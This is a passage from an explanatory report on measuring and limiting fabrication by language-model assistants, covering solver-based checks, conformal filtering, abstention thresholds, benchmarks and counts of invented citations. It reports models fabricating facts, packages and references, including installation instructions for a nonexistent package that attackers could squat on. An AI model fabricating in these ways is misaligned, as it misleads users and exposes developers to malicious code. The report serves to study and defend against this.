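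If the source is a set of rules, software can translate both the rules and the answer into formal logic. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, then checks the answer against the rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model first turns a policy document into variables and rules, which staff can review and test. Several language models then separately translate each answer's claims into those variables. The solver compares the translations and, by default, judges a claim only if they all agree in meaning. It determines whether the claim follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on something that nobody has stated.

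In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of a senior who asks a chatbot whether $35.40 is enough to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot wrongly answers no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, but the rules also let visitors buy credits at a discount, which lowers the cost to $35.34. The solver found this option and returned it as a counterexample. Two Claude models had accepted the chatbot's answer.

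AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure. The research paper behind the service, first released by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reports more than 99% for a different measure, which it calls soundness. The later version by An and colleagues defines it:

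soundness = 1 − wrong approvals ÷ all answers checked

The test involved 1,689 decisions, and in 558 of them the service should not have approved the answer. It approved 10 of those 558 answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. Refusing an answer never lowers this score, so a checker that refused everything would get 100%. One that approved everything would still get 67%.

The 99% is the share of checks that did not end in a wrong approval, not the share of correct answers the service recognised. In the same test, the service approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Of its 179 approvals, 5.6% were wrong. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%.

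An and colleagues argue that soundness matters most to a company with thousands of conversations a day, since a refused answer can be revised or sent to an employee. On that measure, the service beat a panel of three language models that had to agree to approve an answer. The panel wrongly approved 30 answers, though it also approved 32% of the correct ones. About 7.6% of the panel's approvals were wrong, so an approval from the service was only somewhat more reliable than one from the panel.

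The researchers made the wrong answers by editing correct ones, for example by removing a condition, so real errors may be easier or harder to catch. Nobody had reviewed the rules used in this test. In a small study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated the two wrong approvals. However, only about a third of the test cases were new to the reviewers. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

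An approval covers only the facts that the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim extra homework time. The service might approve the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also returns findings without blocking anything, so the developer's code has to withhold the answer.

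### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof checkers such as Lean apply the same principle to mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a small set of fixed rules. An invented step fails whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it. *Position* (2026) contrasts this with trained judges, even the best of which will sometimes accept a false step.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Because a computer checked the proof, nobody has to trust the agents, but someone still has to read the theorem to see what was proved. The theorem assumes that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released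 a proof that needs no such force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A proof checker would still accept the September proof if someone described it as a proof of the November result, because it checks only the formal statement, not the description.

Mason and Anand used Lean to check theorems about language models, and they similarly caution that this does not show whether the definitions match real systems.

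In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett offer a partial test of the translation. A model translates a sentence into logic, translates the logic back into a sentence, and then translates that sentence into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, one of the steps introduced an error. Equivalence is evidence of a correct translation but not proof, because the model could make the same mistake twice.

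A bank can prove that a repayment schedule follows from the formula in a loan contract, but the interest rate in the formula still has to come from the ledger.

### What a 95% checker leaves behind

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 claims and fabricates 2% of them, or 200. A checker that catches 95% of the fabrications stops 190 and lets 10 through, which is 0.1% of all the claims written.

Readers see whole answers, which contain many claims. If each answer has 18 claims, as in the legal tests by Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, and errors are independent, checking reduces the share of answers with at least one fabrication from 30% to 1.8%. A bank that sent 10,000 such answers a day would still send about 180 with a fabricated claim.

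The checker will also block some true claims. The table assumes that the 95% checker wrongly rejects 5% of them, and compares it with a checker that has the rates Hobbs and Hinson measured for their combined system:

| Checker | Fabrications released | True claims blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 |
| Catches 95%, rejects 5% of true claims | 10 | 490 |
| Catches 77.2%, rejects 18.1% of true claims | 46 | 1,774 |

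Most of the claims that either checker blocks are true, because true claims outnumber fabrications 49 to 1. Staff who review the blocked claims may come to expect false alarms.

Now suppose the checker catches 95% of planted errors but shares some of the model's false beliefs and never catches fabrications that rest on them. If s is the share of fabrications that rest on these shared beliefs, the checker misses s + (1 − s) × 0.05 of all fabrications. Tan and colleagues give one estimate of s for models from different companies. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong in the same way. With s at 9.6%, the checker lets through 28 of the 200 fabrications, nearly three times as many as before. If the checker is a copy of the model and s is 50%, it lets through 105.

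If a second checker's errors were independent of the first's, the two together would miss only 0.25% of fabrications, or about one fabricated claim in every 20,000 claims the assistant writes. But if both checkers share the 9.6%, they will both miss at least 19 of the 200 fabrications, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot won't help. A judge that reads the tariff relies less on what it learned in training, so its blind spots may overlap less with the assistant's. The bank can find out by testing the checker on fabrications its own assistant has produced, because the catch rate will then include the effect of shared errors.

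### What text alone cannot reveal

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that sees only true statements, one after another. It has a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements, and can test whether the model can produce a given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether the model ever produces falsehoods. They prove that the detector can succeed only if it could also work out which world it is in, which is impossible for most lists of worlds.

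Suppose a bank's valid reference numbers either stop at some unknown limit or go on forever, and the model can produce any number. A detector given the valid numbers 1 to 500 can't determine whether 501 is invalid or just hasn't come up yet. The same problem arises wherever the examples stop.

If an expert also labels false statements, detection becomes possible for every such list, because any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear with its label. The theorem allows unlimited time and assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, so it gives no estimate of how accurate a real checker would be or how many labelled errors it would need. But it supports training detectors on known errors as well as correct text.

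Mason and Anand ask what a judge can learn from the reply alone. In their example, a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the study's conclusion if the study exists and abstains if it doesn't. A model that has only the question gives each reply with the same probability in both cases. It can't be honest more than half the time in both, because reporting the conclusion and abstaining can't each have a probability above one half.

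Giving the model documents removes that obstacle, but training still provably can't teach it to tell a plausible fabrication from a true claim if checking the fabrication takes more resources than the supervisor has. The supervisor sees the same text in both cases and gives the same reward. Adding judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

These proofs apply only when the judge has nothing but the text. Searching a publication index for Dr. Yamamoto's study can distinguish the two cases, and Mason and Anand accept that such lookups, records of what the system retrieved, and token probabilities fall outside their theorems. Evidence helped in tests by Niwa and colleagues, where GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 when it judged claims from memory and 0.77 when it had the deciding passage.

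Looking up a balance or a tariff rule at the bank takes almost no effort, so the assumption that checks are difficult rarely holds for claims about accounts and fees. It does hold for a claim such as "most customers with an alert avoid the fee" if the bank has never collected the figures. No checker can confirm that claim from its wording, so code should block it.

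## Withholding answers to meet a stated error rate

Most checkers score each claim, and the builder sets the minimum score a claim needs before the customer sees it. A higher cut-off lets fewer errors through but withholds more true claims. The builder can choose the cut-off by weighing the harm of an error against the value of an answer, or calculate it from a sample of labelled answers. The second method gives a proven limit on how often an error gets through.

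### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t.

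| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The first row is the usual scoring of AI tests, under which guessing always has a better expected score than not answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold and penalty in each question, as some school exams do in their instructions. (Their 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2.) If a test doesn't state the penalty, a high one favors cautious models and a low one favors models that guess more. Stating it also lets testers check whether a model answers less often, and more accurately, as the threshold t rises.

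A business can work out t from its own costs. If a right answer saves the bank £5 of staff time and a wrong one costs £45 in refunds and complaints, the penalty is nine times the reward, so t is 0.9.

The rule works only if the confidence figure is accurate. If a model's stated confidence is 90% but only 70% of its answers are right, each answer loses an average of two points (0.7 − 0.3 × 9) under the strictest penalty in the table. The bank therefore needs to base the cut-off on how often answers are right, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

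### Calculating the threshold from labelled answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this without any assumptions about how the model works. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to the claims in a model's answers and call the result conformal factuality. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect n questions like the ones the system will face, and have the model answer them.
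2. Split each answer into claims and give each claim a confidence score.
3. Have people mark every claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. This is the highest score that any of its false claims received.
5. Sort the n thresholds from smallest to largest and pick number ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the error rate the builder will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.
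6. From then on, release only claims that score above that threshold.

One of the bank's labelled answers might look like this:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| An unarranged overdraft costs £15. | 0.95 | Yes |
| There is no fee for the first two days, except on student accounts. | 0.80 | Yes |
| The bank refunds the fee if the customer clears the overdraft within 24 hours. | 0.65 | No |
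| Customers can set up a low-balance alert in the app. | 0.40 | Yes |

The threshold for this answer is 0.65. It removes the invented refund rule, but also the true claim about the alert, which scored lower.

Suppose the bank labels 99 answers and accepts an error in 10% of answers, so n is 99 and α is 0.1. The formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the bank sorts the 99 thresholds and takes the 90th smallest. If that threshold is 0.72, the assistant shows only claims that score above 0.72.

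If the next customer's question comes from the same source as the other 99, the threshold for its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a sorted list of all the thresholds. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, all the false claims in the new answer score 0.72 or less, and the filter removes them.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. Mohri and Hashimoto included random scores as a comparison, and the guarantee covers those too. Poor scores only make the filter remove more true claims. One of their better scores came from having GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contained the claim. Like semantic entropy, this score misses mistakes that the model repeats every time. When such mistakes appear in the labelled answers, they raise the threshold, so the filter removes more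 claims.

The number of labelled answers limits how strict the promise can be. With 99 answers and an α of 0.001, the formula gives the 100th smallest of 99 thresholds, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to withhold everything. To promise at most one faulty answer in 1,000, the bank needs at least 999 labelled answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now an old model, with 50 questions from each of three public datasets. On short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter removed roughly half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount, and the filter removed only about a tenth of the claims.

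### What the 90% refers to

With α set to 0.1, the method guarantees that on average at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. The figure applies to whole answers, not individual claims.

The average covers all the questions, so answers to some kinds of question can contain errors far more often. Suppose 90% of the bank's questions concern everyday fees and 10% concern mortgages. If 95% of the answers about fees are free of errors but only 45% of those about mortgages are, the overall figure is still 90%, even though more than half of the mortgage answers contain errors.

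The guarantee also averages over all the samples the bank might have labelled, but the bank labels only one and keeps the resulting threshold. With a sample of 99 answers, the true rate for that threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto set each threshold from only 25 answers and measured a typical variation of about nine points, though part of that came from testing each threshold on only 25 more answers.

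"False" means judged false by the people who labelled the answers. Mohri and Hashimoto did this themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers. They counted opinions as acceptable and unverifiable claims as errors. To limit fabrication, the bank would need a different rule, with annotators marking a claim as false whenever the tariff and the ledger don't support it, even if the annotators believe it.

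Finally, the guarantee relies on people's labels for separate claims, and it may not hold once claims are merged into prose for customers. In the experiments, GPT-4 merged the surviving claims into a new paragraph, which keeps the guarantee only if GPT-4 adds no claims. The safest option for a builder is to display the surviving claims as a list, exactly as the checker scored them.

### Uneven topics and changing questions

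The proof requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones. If half of the bank's questions suddenly concern mortgages, perhaps because interest rates have jumped, the share of error-free answers in the example falls from 90% to 70%, even though the model and the threshold are unchanged. A new tariff could also lower this share by making previously true claims false.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found the same unevenness in biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages. They grouped the people by page views. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate was higher for obscure people, about whom the model had probably seen less text.

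Their remedy is to let the threshold depend on features of the question, so that the guarantee holds within each group the builder names in advance:

P(no false claim, given that the question is in group G) = 1 − α.

The filter then keeps more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. The bank could name fees and mortgages as groups if it labels enough answers about each. No method can give the same guarantee for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data. The method of Cherian and colleagues can also cover changes in the mix of questions if the builder specifies the kind of change beforehand, but they leave unforeseen changes to future research.

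The biography guarantee was also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers allowed up to three false claims in each biography. They allowed that many because the scores were a poor guide to whether a claim was true.

### Answers filtered down to nothing

An empty answer contains no false claims, so the method counts it as a success. When Mohri and Hashimoto's system filtered a GPT-4 biography of the Colombian athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, it removed every claim, and the reader got only a suggestion to use a search engine.

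Cherian and colleagues address this in two ways, one of which is to combine several scores into a better one, with weights chosen to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions, at a target of 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

Another approach is to lower the guarantee when a strict one would remove most of the answer. The system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability that the resulting answer is free of errors. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. In tests, the stated probabilities were mostly between 50% and 85% and closely matched the share of answers that were free of errors.

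GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the labels in that test by comparing each claim with a reference answer. A language model had also written some of the reference answers. The 63% is therefore the probability that an old model would mark no claim as wrong. Even if doctors had labelled the claims, many patients would want a higher probability. A guarantee whose probability varies suits a search tool whose users will check what they read, but a bank would do better to pass such questions to an employee.

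### Claims that depend on each other

Filtering claims one by one can break an argument. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 wrote two expressions for the slope of a line and then set them equal. The filter removed the second expression but kept the step that used it. That step was true, but a reader could no longer see where it came from.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires every claim to follow from the question, accepted facts and earlier claims. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims rely on which. When the filter removes a claim, it also removes everything that relies on it. The threshold comes from the same kind of calculation as before, applied to whole groups of connected claims.

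On mathematics problems, the system reached 90% by this stricter standard and kept nearly 80% of the claims. At 85%, it kept nearly 90% of them. At the 90% setting, 64% of the error-free solutions still contained the final answer, the same share as with the original method.

A filtered solution can also be a useful starting point for a complete one. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues filtered solutions at their strictest setting and asked the model to fill in the gaps, the error rate was 10%, compared with 28% for the model's first attempts and 26% when the original method did the filtering. The guarantee for the filtered version doesn't cover the completed solutions, because they contain newly generated text.

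The method depends on how well a model can draw the graph. GPT-4o drew poor graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies made no sense because facts about a person's life don't follow from one another. The original method is therefore better for lists of facts, and the graph-based method is better for calculations and arguments.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, replace faulty steps instead of deleting them. Their system checks each step of a scientific solution as the model writes it, using other models and fixed rules such as conservation of energy. If a step fails, the model tries again from the last accepted step. This took an average of 53 seconds per problem. A conformal guarantee would cover the result only if the labelled answers had gone through the same checking and rewriting.

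On a set of physics problems, the system scored 91.7% for "scientific validity" but only 50.1% for accuracy. A solution can obey the laws of physics and still give the wrong answer, so a buyer offered a 90% guarantee would need to know what counts as correct. The evidence is also weak. Mo and colleagues give GPT-4's accuracy on the physics problems as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another. On mathematics problems, their system got 48.9% right, compared with 71.2% for DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary reasoning model.

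### The price in lost answers

How many answers a system has to withhold depends on how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Even a calibrated model's scores may not separate them. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score.

The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. They then calculated how many right answers it would have to withhold to cut its error rate to 5%:

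| AUROC | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% |

Given 1,000 questions, the model in the first row would answer 750 correctly but show only 360 of those answers. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, real confidence scores on factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

These losses come from a simulation of a model that answers from memory, so they don't predict what a particular product would lose. A checker that compares a claim with the bank's tariff has more evidence than a model's own confidence provides, but it faces the same trade-off. Hobbs and Hinson's two fast checkers were highly reliable only on the small share of claims that both were confident about.

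Yona and colleagues suspect that models may never be able to separate their errors perfectly from their correct answers. They suggest that a model should express uncertainty instead of withholding the answer, and that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. This makes sense for a research assistant, whose user can follow up a tentative answer. It doesn't help the bank much, because "I think we refund the fee within 24 hours" still gives the customer a rule that no source contains.

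### How often current models guess

Models differ enormously in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ questions that the model did not answer correctly.

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 59% means that, of the remaining questions, the model answered 59% incorrectly and declined most of the others, not that 59% of its answers were wrong.

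| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The first figure is from the firm's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the other three are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

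A model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and half of the rest wrongly, so it is wrong on 10% of all questions. Another answers 40% correctly and only a fifth of the rest wrongly, so it is wrong on 12%. On Artificial Analysis's current list, the very small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A builder should therefore look at accuracy as well, which is highest for Claude Fable 5.2, at 79%.

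A model can be cautious without becoming less capable overall. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model matched GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general intelligence index, partly because it hallucinated less than earlier Gemini models.

The test's main score also penalises guessing. When the firm launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In the current version, a wrong answer cancels a right one and declining to answer carries no penalty. This is the scoring rule with t = 0.5, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A bank that needs 90% confidence would have to test models under a harsher penalty, which could change the ranking.

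The hallucination rates that developers publish are hard to compare with these figures. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the company changed the model's rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. To interpret a rate of 2%, a buyer needs to know which questions and denominator the developer used.

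### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Some requests have no right answer, so the model should decline every time. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 such programming requests. Some were for things that are mathematically impossible, and others required a software package that doesn't exist. For comparison, they slightly changed some of the requests to make 91 that were possible.

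The 17 models tested all have downloadable weights, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial systems. On the impossible requests, the models invented something in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. In the rest, they found a legitimate way to help, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. The rate of invention ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, a model from 2023. In 1,547 responses to the possible requests, the models wrongly refused only once.

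Larger models fabricated less often than smaller ones, and the improvement was greater for impossible requests than for requests about things that don't exist. On requests that broke a mathematical or logical limit, the fabrication rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. On requests that involved a plausible but fictional package or feature, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can learn from textbooks that no program can do a certain thing, but its training text contains nothing about a name that nobody has ever used.

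One request mentioned a deadline and asked for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that does not exist. 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent and publish harmful code under it, which developers may then install.

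The wording of the request also affected how often models invented something, from 64% of responses when the request was for internal documentation to 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. In 19% of the responses where the model invented something, it warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. A filter that looks for expressions of doubt would therefore also need to block the code.

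Code can check package names without a confidence score by looking each one up in the official registry and rejecting any that isn't there. This check would reject dotenv-vault-lite, but it would miss a real name that belongs to a different package. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the pywfm in the registry is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. A company can catch both errors by keeping a list of approved packages that notes what each one does, and having an employee review requests for any package not on it.

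## Testing the system and wording the promise

Before a bank tells customers how reliable its assistant is, someone has to measure how often the finished system fabricates data. The model supplier's figures are no substitute, because the bank has added its own prompts, documents and checks. Testers ask the assistant a sample of questions, compare its claims with the sources, and calculate the highest error rate consistent with the results.

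### Deciding what counts as a fabrication

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, examined the report's 45 citations. The number of hallucinated citations depends on the definition:

| What counts as hallucinated | Citations | Share |
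|---|---|---|
| The source certainly does not exist | 0 | 0% |
| GPTZero's verdict is "Hallucination", usually for a wrong title plus a wrong author or date | 16 | 36% |
| The verdict is "Hallucination" or "Unsure", which usually means only the title is wrong | 28 | 62% |
| The citation does not accurately point to a real source | 40 | 89% |

The last two rows differ by 12 citations that were too vague for GPTZero to identify a source.

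GPTZero also checked whether the other 33 sources supported KPMG's claims. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, whereas six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones did. Graders therefore need to record separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the sentence.

For the bank, a fabrication could be any statement about the bank, its products or the customer's account that neither the current tariff nor the ledger supports. The graders also need written rulings on borderline cases. For example, a true statement that appears in neither source would count as a fabrication, a misreported grace period would be counted separately, and "I understand this is frustrating" would be skipped because it states no fact about the bank.

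Two people should grade the same answers separately. Their overall agreement is a poor measure of whether the definition of fabrication works. Suppose each marks 20 of 1,000 claims as fabricated, but only 10 are the same. The graders agree on 98% of all claims, but on only a third of the 30 that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The graders should discuss the 20 disputed claims, make the definition more precise and try again on new answers.

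### Ordinary and hostile questions

The main sample should be a random selection of real customer questions, including routine ones. Before launch, the bank can take them from call-centre records. If mistakes about mortgages would be especially serious, it can sample extra mortgage questions and report those results separately.

To find faults they can fix, testers also need questions written to provoke a fabrication. Some should contain a false premise, such as "How do I claim my 24-hour refund?", and others should ask about things the tariff doesn't cover. The failure rate on these questions depends on how inventive the testers are, so it shouldn't be averaged with the rate on other questions.

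A test can miss a type of fabrication if its prompts don't elicit it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. The models wrote no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request them, so a test using only such prompts would have missed every invented reference.

Graders also need the sources as they stood when the assistant answered. A balance changes from day to day, so the test software should save the ledger record and the tariff with each answer. The bank can plant fabrications in some answers to find out how many the graders overlook.

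### How many clean checks a promise needs

If a system fabricates data in a share p of its answers, the chance of finding no fabrications in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if the bank checks 300 answers and finds no fabrications, it can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, if n answers contain no fabrications, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

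Finding a few fabrications doesn't ruin the test, but the same promise then needs a larger sample:

| Fabrications found | Checks needed for "below 1%" | Checks needed for "below 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 475,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 780 | 780,000 |

The bank has to choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding questions until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

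The checks must also be independent, and claims in the same answer usually aren't. If the search fetches the wrong tariff, every claim based on it may be wrong. Suppose the graders check 300 claims from only 17 answers. In the worst case, these amount to 17 independent checks and support only a promise of "below 16%". Counting each answer as one check is safer.

Fabrications that the graders miss also weaken the result. If the graders catch only 80% of planted fabrications, 300 clean answers count as about 240, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

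The bank should repeat the test after every change of model, prompt or data, with new questions each time. Developers will have fixed the faults the old questions exposed, so those questions would make the system look better than it is. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If ten successive versions all have a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will answer 300 questions without an error. The bank should therefore record failed tests as well as the one that passed. A supplier may update a hosted model, so the bank should log the version and grade a fresh sample regularly.

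Values that code copies are easy to test in large samples. A program can compare 300,000 displayed balances with the ledger, and any mismatch reveals a fault in the code. Checking 300,000 explanations is far harder because somebody has to read them.

### How errors add up in a long answer

If 99% of claims are sound and errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of containing no errors. For 99% of such answers to contain no errors, the assistant could make only about one error per 5,000 claims. Showing that rate by testing individual claims would take about 15,000 independent checks that find no errors.

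In practice, errors often cluster in the same answers, which leaves more answers without errors. If one answer in 20 has errors in a fifth of its claims and the others have none, the error rate per claim is still 1%, but 95% of answers have no errors. The bank can't work out one rate from the other without knowing how errors cluster, so it should measure the rate per answer directly.

### The rates that Pieces advertised

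Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate", and the two sides settled in 2024.

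Showing that the rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks that find none. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a test. But if one clinician took ten minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work. Software could check them faster, but the company would then have to establish how many severe errors the software missed.

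The advertised figures also leave the unit unclear. If the rate is per summary, up to 54 of the 5.4 million summaries could contain a severe hallucination. If it is per sentence, the number could be many times higher.

Under the settlement, Pieces must explain what its advertised metrics mean or have an auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one, and Pieces said it was not a financial settlement. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The public accounts of the dispute therefore don't establish the true rate.

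### Invented citations in real documents

Tests measure what a system does with chosen questions. Counts from published documents instead show which errors got past the people who used AI.

The largest such count is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They took 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers, looked up the titles in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for any still missing. Some real references never match, for example because of formatting errors. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they used it as a baseline and treated the later excess as hallucinated.

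By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical papers), 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). For all of 2025, the researchers estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections, assuming the trend up to August continued.

Most affected papers contained only a few nonexistent references, which makes them easy to overlook. An estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When bioRxiv preprints with nonexistent references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there.

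The method estimates a total but can't prove that a particular reference is invented. It also assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level. Because it checks only titles, it misses real papers cited for claims they don't contain. Zhao and colleagues consider this the more common problem and regard their total as a lower limit.

None of these percentages measures how often a model invents references. The 0.39% for arXiv is a share of all references, including those that people found themselves. If models had supplied 5% of the references, 7.8% of the models' references would be invented, compared with about 1% if they had supplied 40%. Nobody knows what share models supplied, or how many invented references authors removed before submitting. In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues review, models asked directly for references hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of them.

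Court cases pose the same problem. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It had 712 entries in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

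A false citation gets onto the list only if somebody notices it, a court addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The increase could reflect more use of AI, more careful judges or both. In a statement quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says the list doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

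In the KPMG report, 40 of 45 citations were faulty. That rate doesn't indicate how reliable consulting reports usually are, because the report is a single document that GPTZero found with an automated search for hallucinated citations. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* says that the Financial Times verified the errors and that the organisations named in the false case studies disputed the claims. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, or how extensively.

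Such counts still help a tester see which errors people tend to miss, so the bank can include those errors among its planted fabrications.

### What suppliers promise

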